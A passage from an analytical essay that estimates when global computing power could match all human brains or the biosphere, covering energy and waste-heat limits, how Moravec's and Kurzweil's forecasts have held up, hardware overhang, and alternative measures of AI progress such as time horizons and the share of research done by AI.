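or early 2033. The table repeats the calculation for the other thresholds. Its last column uses a doubling time of 1.7 years, the pace the stock would eventually settle to if spending on chips stopped rising and only their performance per dollar improved. Those dates are a year or two late, because the stock would go on growing faster than that for a while after spending levelled off. An asterisk marks the rows that compare FLOP with molecular events.

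| Threshold | Operations per second | Doublings needed | Date, doubling every 10 months | Date, doubling every 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brain | 10^15 | none | passed about 1987 | passed about 1987 |
| All brains, low | 8 × 10^22 | 0.7 | 2027 | 2028 |
| All brains, central | 8 × 10^24 | 7.3 | 2033 | 2039 |
| All brains, high | 8 × 10^26 | 14.0 | 2038 | 2050 |
| Biosphere, nucleotides copied* | 2.5 × 10^29 | 22.3 | 2045 | 2064 |
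| Biosphere, bio-ops, low* | 10^33 | 34.2 | 2055 | 2085 |
| Biosphere, bio-ops, high* | 10^35 | 40.9 | 2061 | 2096 |

The date when the world's computers matched one brain comes from historical data. Running the formula backwards at today's pace would wrongly give 2005, because computing used to grow more slowly. By Hilbert and López's totals, the world's computers passed 10^15 instructions per second around 1987 and 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, in the mid-1990s. Hilbert and López themselves give 1999, because they assume a brain produces about 10^17 nerve impulses per second and count only general-purpose computers.

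### How far the dates could move

Raising a threshold tenfold delays its crossing by 3.3 doublings, which take 2.8 years if computing power doubles every ten months and 5.6 years if it doubles every 1.7 years. The low and high estimates for the brain differ by four orders of magnitude, so the possible dates for the all-brains crossing span 11 years at the faster rate, even if everything else is known exactly.

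Errors in the stock matter less. If the true figure is 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, every future date in the ten-month column is about a year too early. If it is 2 × 10^23 FLOP/s, those dates are less than two years too late. Counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the stock, which makes the dates one doubling time earlier.

The growth rate is a bigger problem, especially for the distant thresholds. Changing the doubling time from ten months to 1.7 years delays the central all-brains crossing by 6 years and the highest bio-op crossing by 35. Recent data don't show clearly which rate to use. Epoch AI finds that the computing added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Its earlier estimate that total AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 would bring the central all-brains crossing forward to 2031.

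Forecasters have sometimes been too cautious. Lingam and colleagues cite a prediction by the Chinese technology company Huawei that global computing would reach about 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. On the ten-month trend, computing reaches that level in late 2027.

The formula is also flawed because it gives a date for any threshold, however high. Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, repeats the forecaster Theodore Modis's argument that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. If computing power follows such a curve, machines would never reach a threshold above its plateau.

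The starred dates depend on the unit as well. Counting transistor switchings, at about 15,000 per FLOP, would move the two bio-op crossings about 12 years earlier, to 2043 and 2049. The energy needed would stay the same, because the choice of unit doesn't affect how much power a chip uses.

### How much power the crossings would take

The next table converts the thresholds to power. The first column of figures uses the H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The second assumes efficiency improves by 40 percent a year until the date in the ten-month column above. The last gives the Landauer limit, assuming 100 bit erasures per FLOP, in line with Laughlin's count of bit operations. For scale, the world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, people use about 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, and the Earth receives 170,000 terawatts of sunlight.

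| Threshold | At H100 efficiency | On the efficiency trend | At the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All brains, central | 6 TW | 0.7 TW | 2 MW |
| All brains, high | 570 TW | 11 TW | 240 MW |
| Nucleotides copied* | 180,000 TW | 350 TW | 75 GW |
| Bio-ops, low* | 7 × 10^8 TW | 49,000 TW | 300 TW |
| Bio-ops, high* | 7 × 10^10 TW | 760,000 TW | 30,000 TW |

These figures cover only the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and the rest of the building. The 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent derived earlier from OpenAI's capacity corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. With today's hardware, matching all human brains would take between 9 and 14 terawatts, several times the world's electricity supply.

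Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every two years. In *Bit operations*, Laughlin found that supercomputers became a thousand times more efficient over twenty years, or 41 percent a year, which is almost the same rate.

An old forecast by Lahoz-Beltra of the internet's electricity use shows how badly an energy projection can go wrong. He started from estimates that the internet used 30 gigawatts, or 2 percent of the world's electricity, and that stored information doubled every two years. He predicted that the internet would need 66 percent of the world's electricity by 2045 and all of it by 2062. These figures imply that the share rises by two percentage points a year, which is linear growth rather than the exponential growth he describes. If electricity use had doubled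 along with stored information, the internet's share would have reached 100 percent by about 2025. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours that year, between 1 and 2 percent of the world's electricity.

For a long time, efficiency gains offset most of the growth in computing. Sandberg wrote in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, an older post on his blog aleph.se, that capacity and efficiency were growing at about the same pace, so they cancelled out. But computing now grows about 2.3-fold a year and efficiency only 1.4-fold, so the power it uses grows by more than 60 percent a year. Epoch AI also finds in *AI energy use* that demand for AI computing is outpacing efficiency.

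### Could the world match all human brains in the 2030s?

On the ten-month trend, the power used by AI chips and the data centres around them would rise from about 44 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to about 1.1 terawatts in early 2033. That would be 25 times the 2026 level and nearly a third of the electricity the world now generates.

Builders can put up a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, according to Epoch AI, so no single site is the obstacle. The largest planned site it lists, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Matching all human brains at the central estimate would take 8 billion H100-equivalents, or more than 2,000 Hyperions. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. At that ratio, matching all human brains would take 3.2 billion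 chips, though future chips will probably be faster.

Funding may limit growth before electricity does. The 2033 date assumes that AI spending keeps growing by about 70 percent a year, which would take it past a tenth of world output around 2031. If spending instead grew at that rate only through 2028, then stayed flat at nearly $3 trillion a year while performance per dollar kept rising by 49 percent a year, cumulative sales would pass 8 billion H100-equivalents in 2035. If energy efficiency stayed on trend, running them would take about 500 gigawatts, or a seventh of present world electricity generation. That would require a huge amount of construction, but it doesn't look physically impossible.

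The efficiency trend might not last much longer than that. The lowest energy that Ho and colleagues list for switching a logic gate is 10^-16 joules. If the arithmetic in one 16-bit multiplication takes about 500 switchings, such gates could deliver at most 2 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, even without counting memory and wiring. That is 14 times the H100's efficiency, and chips improving by 40 percent a year would reach it in eight years. Even if progress stopped there, the central all-brains threshold would need only about 600 gigawatts. The high estimate would need 60 terawatts, three times all the energy people use, so if it is right, the crossing should come much later than 2038.

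### Could machines match the biosphere on Earth?

At the H100's efficiency, matching the nucleotide count would take slightly more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Matching even the low bio-op count would take about 4,000 times that sunlight. Improving efficiency by 40 percent a year isn't enough to make the dates in the first table feasible. Reaching the low bio-op count in 2055 would take 49,000 terawatts, more than a quarter of the incoming sunlight.

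A more realistic way to date the crossing is to fix the available power and calculate when chips would be efficient enough. With 10 terawatts for chips, about three times present electricity generation, matching the nucleotide count requires 18,000 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency improves 40 percent a year, that takes 29 years and moves the crossing from 2045 to 2056. With only one terawatt, it takes another seven years, until about 2063. The gates described above cannot provide an 18,000-fold gain, so either of these later dates requires someone to invent a very different kind of hardware.

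The bio-op count is harder to match because the Landauer limit sets a minimum energy for each erasure. At 100 erasures per FLOP, 10^33 FLOP/s needs at least 300 terawatts and 10^35 needs at least 30,000. Chips whose energy efficiency improves by 40 percent a year would not reach the limit until about 2070. Solar panels that convert a fifth of an average 180 watts of sunlight per square metre would have to cover an area about the size of Brazil to supply 300 terawatts, and more than the Earth's entire surface to supply 30,000.

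A bio-op is arguably a much smaller event than a FLOP, so one erased bit is a closer match. On that assumption, the power needed falls to between 3 and 300 terawatts, and the low end of the threshold looks attainable with hardware near the Landauer limit. Reversible computing could also reduce the power needed, because it avoids erasing bits and so is not bound by that limit. But Scharf and Witkowski caution that it may be slower, which is a problem when the aim is to match a rate.

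Laughlin, Adams and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by extrapolating the power that computing uses. As Centauri Dreams reports, they estimated that artificial computing used 2 × 10^-7 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or about 34 gigawatts, and would need all of it in roughly a century. Power use would have to double 22 times, once every four and a half years, which is growth of 17 percent a year. AI's power use is now growing much faster. If it kept rising by 64 percent a year from 44 gigawatts, it would equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 31 years. This is mostly evidence that the present growth has to end well before then.

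They also argue that AI would have to become superhuman and transform civilisation before this energy crisis, or the shortage would prevent a singularity. The deadline seems fairly loose for thresholds based on human brains, since matching all human brains at the central estimate would take well under a hundred-thousandth of the incoming sunlight if efficiency stays on trend. The biosphere thresholds, however, could require more energy than is available.

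### Waste heat

Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the main limit on AI in the coming decades will be how much heat the Earth can get rid of, rather than data or capital. They distinguish solar and wind power, which redirect energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, from fossil and nuclear fuels, which add new heat. They describe an absolute limit beyond which ecosystems would collapse, but don't put a number on it.

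A rough number for the warming is easy to get. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space at an effective temperature of about 255 kelvin. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so for a small amount of added heat *P*,

warming ≈ (255 / 4) × *P* / (1.2 × 10^17 watts).

The 1.1 terawatts needed to match all human brains in 2033 would directly warm the planet by less than a thousandth of a degree. If the electricity came from fossil fuels, the carbon dioxide would be a far more serious problem. At 300 terawatts, the least that 10^33 FLOP/s could use, the direct warming is about 0.16 degrees, and climate feedbacks could increase it. At 30,000 terawatts it is about 15 degrees. Waste heat is therefore an obstacle to matching the biosphere's chemistry, but not to matching human brains. Solar power would avoid most of this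 heat, although dark panels absorb more sunlight than the pale desert they might cover.

Zhu and Zhu don't want AI to slow down, because they expect it to save more energy than it uses. Their example is finding better routes for more than 40,000 large ships, which they say takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and could save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They sketch four possible futures:

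- Without AI, energy use grows along with the economy until it passes the Earth's limit.
- AI saves energy, and people reinvest the savings in more computing, keeping total heat near today's level.
- People keep much of the saving, so total heat falls below today's level.
- Computing expands until total heat almost reaches the Earth's limit.

They favour staying close to the second. The ship example may well be right, but it can't justify unlimited growth, since people use only about 20 terawatts in total and AI can't save more than that. Even if computing used all 20 terawatts, it would reach only 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s at the H100's efficiency, enough to match all human brains at the central estimate. At the Landauer limit it would reach 7 × 10^31 FLOP/s, which is more than the nucleotide count but less than 10^33. In their preferred future, computing therefore couldn't match the bio-op count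 on Earth unless one bio-op is worth much less than one FLOP.

Moving data centres into space would remove the restriction. The 7 × 10^20 watts that H100s would need for 10^33 FLOP/s is only about two millionths of the Sun's output. But machines in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, and Zhu and Zhu expect a gigawatt-scale cluster to need fins covering several square kilometres. They add that such a data centre would have to run long enough to make up for the heat its launch released on Earth.

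### How Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates have held up

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted what a fixed sum would buy, so their predictions depend on the price of computing rather than the world's total computing power. Moravec expected cheap machines to match the brain's speed and memory in the 2020s. If "cheap" means $1,000, the speed has arrived on time, at least for the processor. Epoch AI puts the price of AMD's MI300X chip in early 2024 at $12,500 and its performance at 1.3 H100-equivalents. That comes to about 10^14 FLOP/s per $1,000, which is Moravec's figure for the brain. However, $1,000 doesn't buy a whole MI300X, and a working computer costs more than its processor.

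The lower synapse count used earlier needs about 60 terabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and costs around $25,000. At that price, $1,000 buys about 3 gigabytes, almost 20,000 times too little. Slower kinds of memory are cheaper, but with them the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

Kurzweil set a harder target of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2023. An H100 at $25,000 provided 4 × 10^13 per $1,000 that year, so he was off by a factor of 500. By the end of 2026, $1,000 buys about 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1/200 of his target. At 49 percent growth a year, closing that gap takes another 13 years, until around 2040. Much of the gap comes from his high estimate of the brain's computing power. On the same trend, $1,000 would buy Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s in 2032.

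He also predicted that around 2049, $1,000 would buy as much computing as all human brains combined, or 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. Going from one brain to ten billion in 26 years requires computing per dollar to grow 2.4-fold a year. He expected growth to speed up, but the rate for AI chips has been only 1.49-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, $1,000 would not match all human brains until near the end of the century. The world's total computing would pass the same figure by about 2037 on the ten-month trend.

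Energy makes the 2049 date look even less likely. Even if each calculation erased only one bit, the $1,000 machine would use at least 600 kilowatts. At 100 erasures per calculation it would use 60 megawatts, and an hour of electricity at five cents per kilowatt-hour would cost more than the machine. The machine would therefore have to be a reversible computer.

The same problem applies to his landmark for the mid-2040s, when he expects each year's new computing to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. Using his figure for all human brains, that is 2 × 10^35 calculations per second, twice the top of the bio-op range. If each calculation required 100 erasures at the Landauer limit, running one year's new machines would take 60,000 terawatts, a third of the sunlight reaching the Earth.

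## Judging whether passing the human brain is a turning point

The world's computers passed the processing rate of one human brain decades ago, and on present trends they may pass the combined rate of all human brains in the 2030s. Moravec and Kurzweil both expected such growth to transform the world, though for different reasons, and later writers on AI risk added an argument about spare hardware. Enough of these thresholds have been passed to test the arguments' predictions.

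### Does intelligence wait for hardware?

Moravec drew on thirty years of work in computer vision, his own field. There, 1 MIPS had been enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track patches of grey as a smart bomb does, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a rough sense of the space around it. He concluded that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to its researchers.

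He thought this also explained why AI had disappointed for so long. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers kept using machines of about 1 MIPS. They had started on the largest computers available, then lost funding and moved to cheaper ones, so better hardware cut their costs without giving them more speed. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost only $1,000 and nobody needed anything cheaper. The power available to a typical AI program then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print and transcribe speech.

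Chess gave him a test, because computer companies had always lent chess programmers their best machines. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was worth

2 × 10^8 × 16,000 ≈ 3 × 10^12 instructions per second,

or a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to something as unnatural as chess, and took the near-tie as support for his estimate.

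This test is much weaker than it looked. The modern chess program Stockfish can match Deep Blue's playing strength on a 486 personal computer from 1994, which ran at less than 100 MIPS. That is under a millionth of Moravec's figure for the brain, so the figure of one thirtieth depended heavily on how people wrote chess programs in 1997. Another of his examples has the same problem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, after running for five weeks at 50 MIPS. It used about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions, which one brain would carry out in about a second and a half at Moravec's rate.

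Moravec could reply that people are bad at proofs and chess. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. A machine would need something like 10^14 instructions per second only on the peaks, where evolution has put most of the brain's power to use. This reply saves the argument, but it means chess was never a good test of it. Computers also haven't improved in the order he pictured, since programs now converse fluently while robots still struggle with housework.

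In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Hanson (1998) asked whose computer is supposed to determine how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, we could speed up AI by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. He also pointed out that many researchers had deliberately avoided fields like vision and chess, where processing speed limited progress, and worked on problems they thought were limited by lack of knowledge. Faster machines might not help these researchers much.

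Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and human-level AI takes 10^8 MIPS. Closing the millionfold gap takes 20 doublings, or 20 years. Firing half the researchers and doubling the computing power of the rest saves one year. Keeping only ten researchers saves six years, provided those ten can make all the discoveries themselves. He doubted that they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and therefore on the number of attempts. He also granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received an enormous amount of computing power.

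So hardware determines the pace of progress only while enough people are working on the software to keep up with it. This claim is more modest than the one in his paper and much easier to believe.

### Where Kurzweil's billionfold comes from

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, doesn't treat parity with humanity as the turning point. For the early 2030s he expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computing. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so one year's new machines would perform

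10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second,

his rounded figure for all human brains. He says this won't be the Singularity, because it doesn't yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's production would then reach 10^35, a billion times all human intelligence today, and on that basis he sets the date at 2045.

The factor of a billion has no special significance. It comes from dividing a trillion-dollar annual budget by $1,000, the price of computing power equal to humanity's in the year chosen. An annual budget of $100 billion would give a factor of 100 million. AI Impacts objects that a factor of a billion might set an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened, but that it is unclear why parity in the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive.

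Kurzweil's description of parity makes the delay harder to understand. He argues that machines equal to us in capacity would be more powerful than us, because they would combine human pattern recognition with accurate memory, share their skills instantly and always run at peak capacity. He is wrong about peak capacity for present machines, which average about a fifth of their peak on the rough estimate given earlier. His claim about sharing is much stronger. One of his companies spent years teaching a computer to recognise speech, and anyone could then copy the result in seconds, whereas people can't copy a skill such as speaking French from one another. Even so, as AI Impacts notes, having some advantages over people doesn't make a given machine better overall.

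Kurzweil also defines the Singularity differently on the book's website, where he calls machines that match human intelligence "just the precursor". The Singularity itself comes when machines have access to their own design and improve it in ever faster cycles, until unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. Such a feedback loop might start with far less computing than 10^35 calculations per second, or fail to start even with far more. His 2045 date is based on the quantity of computing, so it can't be used to predict when the loop would start.

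According to the publisher's description, Kurzweil's later book keeps the 2045 date but changes the prediction. The new prediction is that by then people will connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold.

### What happened after the earlier crossings

In 2007, the combined computing power of the world's general-purpose computers was well above even the high estimate for one human brain. Gillings and colleagues conclude that information technology has vastly exceeded the cognitive capacity of any single human being, a decade earlier than predicted. But nothing by 2007 looked like the arrival of a superhuman intellect, and most of those computers were running spreadsheets, web browsers and games.

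Single machines crossed the threshold soon afterwards. IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. AI didn't visibly change course in 2008, but it did in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after Frontier's record. However, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's model on other machines.

Moravec had predicted that the first crossing would pass quietly. He expected the supercomputers of about 2008 to be more than powerful enough to imitate a human mind, but he thought their owners would use them for physics. Nobody would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to one artificial person, he wrote, "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". His argument concerns cheap machines, so the uneventful years after 2008 don't count against it, though they do count against the idea that a crossing is a turning point in itself.

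The visible breaks came from training neural networks, and the first needed surprisingly little hardware. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with AlexNet, a network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. Together the cards peaked at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one three-hundredth of the central estimate for a brain.

Comparing totals fits the record better than comparing rates. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would have performed about 10^24 FLOP by that age. Training runs passed this total in 2021 or 2022, shortly before ChatGPT. By Epoch AI's estimates, training took about 20 times this total for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 500 times for Grok 4. The match with ChatGPT's release may be luck, because the uncertainty about the brain's computing rate would allow any crossing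 date from about 2017 to 2025. Cotra included the same comparison among her biological anchors but gave it only 5 percent weight. Still, training compute at least measures something engineers do to make a system capable, unlike the number of computers in the world.

Moravec's forecast of the 2020s looks rather good, since affordable processors and capable AI arrived in the same decade. But he had been wrong in an early article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which said human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade", meaning the 1980s. He also foresaw that developers would train programs on big computers and copy them to small ones, but he suggested that the big computers might be 1,000 times as powerful, and the real ratio is now in the millions.

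Kurzweil correctly expected capable software in the 2020s, but he was wrong about how people would build it. He thought engineers would learn the methods of intelligence from the brain, and called it conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Neuroscientists are still far from having such models. Developers instead trained large networks, only loosely inspired by neurons, on text, images and other data.

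The view that hardware never mattered fits the record worst. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held in the 1970s that existing computers were sufficient and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. The field did need new ideas, but a training run of 10^24 operations would take about 30 billion years at 1 MIPS.

### How much computing a language model uses to answer

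A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For each token it uses every active parameter (every adjustable number that takes part in that step) in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second.

The leading AI companies keep their models' sizes secret, but some other companies publish theirs. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion of them for each token. The table uses an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second for one user, perhaps fifteen times as fast as a person talks. The two larger model sizes in the table are round guesses that probably cover most of today's leading models.

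| Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP/s for one user | Share of a brain at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 billion (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^12 | 0.4% |
| 100 billion | 2 × 10^11 | 10^13 | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10^12 | 10^14 | 10% |

When a model processes a very long document, looking back over the earlier text can double these figures or more. Even then, the middle row would be only a few percent of the central estimate for a brain. A model of that size that reasons for 10,000 tokens before answering uses 2 × 10^15 FLOP, equivalent to about two seconds of one brain's computation.

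This gap has several possible explanations, and more than one may be correct. The brain may need much less than 10^15 FLOP/s, since the middle row falls at the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Writing may be a small part of what the brain does, because a person at a keyboard is also seeing, sitting upright and forming memories. The model may also do less than a person does when writing the same words. The FLOP count doesn't show which explanations are correct, but it does show that a machine can do a good deal of valuable intellectual work at about a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain.

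The smallest machine that can run a model is much larger than the table suggests, because it must hold the whole model in memory. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least nine H100s, or about nine brains' worth of FLOP/s. The figure for each user is low only because one set of chips serves many people at once.

### Spare hardware and instant copies

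AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. Owners could then switch their hardware to the new software, and many such systems would exist almost as soon as the first. If the software were developed while hardware was still expensive, the first powerful systems would be costly and rare.

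This argument gives the world's total computing power a practical meaning, because dividing it by what one copy needs shows how many copies the world could run. AI Impacts adds that the first roughly human-like program may need much less hardware than its developers have, and that giving it the rest might quickly make it superhuman.

The term "compute overhang" has caused a lot of confusion. The LessWrong post *taboo compute overhang* reports that researchers use it in several senses. In the author's informal poll, the most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this concept useless because whether hardware is enough depends on how good the algorithms are. It argues that forecasts should be based on how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could choose to use, not on the global supply.

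The global overhang looks small at present. Five leading developers were using around 38 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If one of their new models could take over all the rest, the computing power behind such models would grow only 2.6-fold. Phones and home computers would add little, because most have too little memory to hold a large model. Companies have bought most of their AI chips since 2023 because they already had models to run on them, so hardware hasn't been piling up for lack of software.

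By contrast, devrandom (2024) argues in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* that a laboratory could run millions of copies of a human-level language model on the hardware used to train it. The figures above support this. If Grok 4's training took 100 days, it needed about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, while one copy with 100 billion active parameters uses 10^13 FLOP/s. That is enough for six million copies, or between one and two million if the chips run at only a quarter of their training speed when answering questions.

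But developers have been able to run many copies of every large model for several years, and the release of GPT-4 didn't add millions of capable workers to the economy overnight. Copying a model multiplies only what it can already do. The overhang would be dramatic only for a model that could do whole jobs without help, and we can't predict when one will arrive from the size of the hardware stock.

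### How much of the progress is software?

The usual objection to hardware forecasts is that software matters just as much. According to a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, cited in LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem over fifteen years. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. In chess, software accounts for a factor of at least 30,000 between Deep Blue and Stockfish running on an old PC.

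A lack of software can also limit what hardware can do for a very long time. In 1998, in the discussion of Moravec's paper that includes Hanson's comments, systems architect Dan Clemmensen calculated that reprogrammable chips costing less than $6,000 could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for any task. If so, he wrote, the hardware for human-level AI was already available, and the rest was "merely" a matter of programming.

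Defenders of the hardware view can reasonably reply that researchers find better software by running experiments, and that faster machines let them run more. Neural networks are the best example, since the basic ideas were decades old by 2012, but nobody could show how well they worked at scale until the hardware was cheap enough.

Recent evidence supports the view that progress depends on both computing power and new methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5, released in 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at most difficult tasks. OpenAI had found that it could gain more from extra training in reasoning than from making the initial training larger. Epoch AI doesn't expect the next generation to use less computing again, so the new method seems to have replaced raw computing for a while and then become another use for it.

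According to *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane*, which summarizes an influential forecast, the number of AI models that the world can run is growing 25-fold a year. The stock of AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the remaining tenfold growth must come from models that do the same work with less computing. By this rough estimate, hardware accounts for a little over a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

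Better software changes what a fixed threshold in FLOP/s means. If the computing needed for a given job falls tenfold every year, three years of better software do as much as a thousandfold increase in hardware, which would take more than seven years at 2.5-fold growth a year. A forecast based on hardware alone would then give dates that are too late for most jobs. It could also give dates that are too early for some, because nobody yet has a method for the jobs that AI can't do, however much computing is available.

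### Can an exponential curve have a turning point?

An exponential curve has no special point of its own. If computing doubles every *T* years, then

2^((*t* + *s*)/*T*) = 2^(*s*/*T*) × 2^(*t*/*T*),

so moving *s* years along the curve is the same as changing the scale of the vertical axis. The "knee" where growth seems to take off depends only on how someone drew the chart. In an essay for The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly makes a related objection to Kurzweil's charts of major events in history. They plot time on a logarithmic scale that counts backwards from the present, and on such a scale growth always seems to shoot up "just about now", whatever year it is.

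Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that he never meant the Singularity to be a point of infinity. He compares it to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities aren't infinite but are high enough to make it difficult to see past from outside. This answers the charge that he confuses exponential growth with growth to infinity. It doesn't help much with the date, because nobody has a formula for how much machine intelligence makes the future unforeseeable, as physicists have for locating an event horizon from the black hole's mass.

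A better reply is that something other than the curve's shape can make a point on it special. Water heated at a steady rate boils at 100°C because of the properties of water, not because the heating changes. Passing the brain could matter in the same way if machines became able at that point to do a person's work for less than the person's wage. But that depends on what machines can do and what they cost. One brain's worth of FLOP/s is at best a rough indicator of this, and a billion times humanity's worth doesn't indicate it.

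### Do scattered machines add up to anything?

Another objection to adding up the world's computers is that billions of separate devices don't make one mind. Moravec found that combined processing power can mean little in practice when he worked with the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors. He told Hanson that he tried half a dozen ways to run a robot's mapping program on 4,096 of them. The program repeatedly had to line up two different grids of data, and messages between processors were slow, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on the ordinary computer on his desk.

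This objection no longer matters much for the comparison with a single brain. Fast links connect the chips at the largest AI site, and together those chips have the computing power of about 1.5 million brains at the central estimate. Anyone who doubts the world total can compare the brain with that site instead.

Copies of an AI model don't have to form a single mind to be compared with all human brains together. A large company isn't a single mind either. The copies have an advantage over employees because each one knows everything the model learned in training. But they also share the model's blind spots, so a million copies working on a problem will probably try fewer different approaches than a million people would.

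### Measures that come closer to the point

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) place the turning point when AI matches humans in research rather than in FLOP/s. They argue that AI systems able to replace human researchers would drive a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They measure AI labour in units of human researchers, and Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, says this labour is growing more than twentyfold a year. Forethought says that even if improvements slowed to half their rate, AI labour could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. The arithmetic works, because halving 25-fold annual growth on a logarithmic scale leaves fivefold annual growth, which multiplies the total by about ten million over ten years.

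This count includes what a model costs to run and whether it can do the job, both of which a computing total leaves out. The difficulty is deciding what counts as equivalent to a researcher. At a tenth of their combined peak of 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s, the world's AI chips could run

4 × 10^21 / 10^13 = 4 × 10^8

copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters. The world has roughly ten million researchers, so there could already be about 40 copies for each of them. Research has plainly not become 40 times faster. Either present models are worth only a small fraction of a researcher each, or other things, such as laboratory experiments, limit how much the extra thinking achieves. Probably both are true. The number of copies becomes informative only with an estimate of their quality, and most of the disagreement about AI's effects is about that estimate.

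The research organisation METR measures quality more directly. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, that it has also timed skilled people on, and fits a curve of roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person takes and *b* sets how sharply success falls off on longer tasks. The remaining number, *h*, is the system's *time horizon*, the length of task that it completes half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the system itself needs. METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

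A time horizon reflects better software as well as more hardware. If it stops growing while computing power continues to grow, it can show that a forecast based on hardware is failing. However, most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, which isn't true of much human work. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for a worker whose mistakes are expensive. Because the tasks must be long enough that the best systems fail at them, the test also becomes harder and more expensive to run as the systems improve.

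The share of AI research that AI itself does is the measure closest to Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity, because it tracks whether machines are improving their own design. No FLOP/s figure does this. But it needs careful reading. If people still do a fraction 1 − *s* of the work, and the rest takes no time at all, research speeds up by at most

1 / (1 − *s*).

Automating 80 percent of the work can speed it up at most fivefold, and automating 99 percent at most a hundredfold, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks. The share of work done by AI systems can also rise without any speed-up, if they take on large amounts of work that nobody would have bothered to do before. A laboratory that reports this share should therefore also report whether its models are improving faster than they did when people did all the work.

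## Judging whether passing the biosphere is a turning point

The argument that passing the biosphere would be a turning point comes from evolutionary biology. Gillings and colleagues think digital information is starting to change life as deeply as DNA and language did.

### From DNA to digital code

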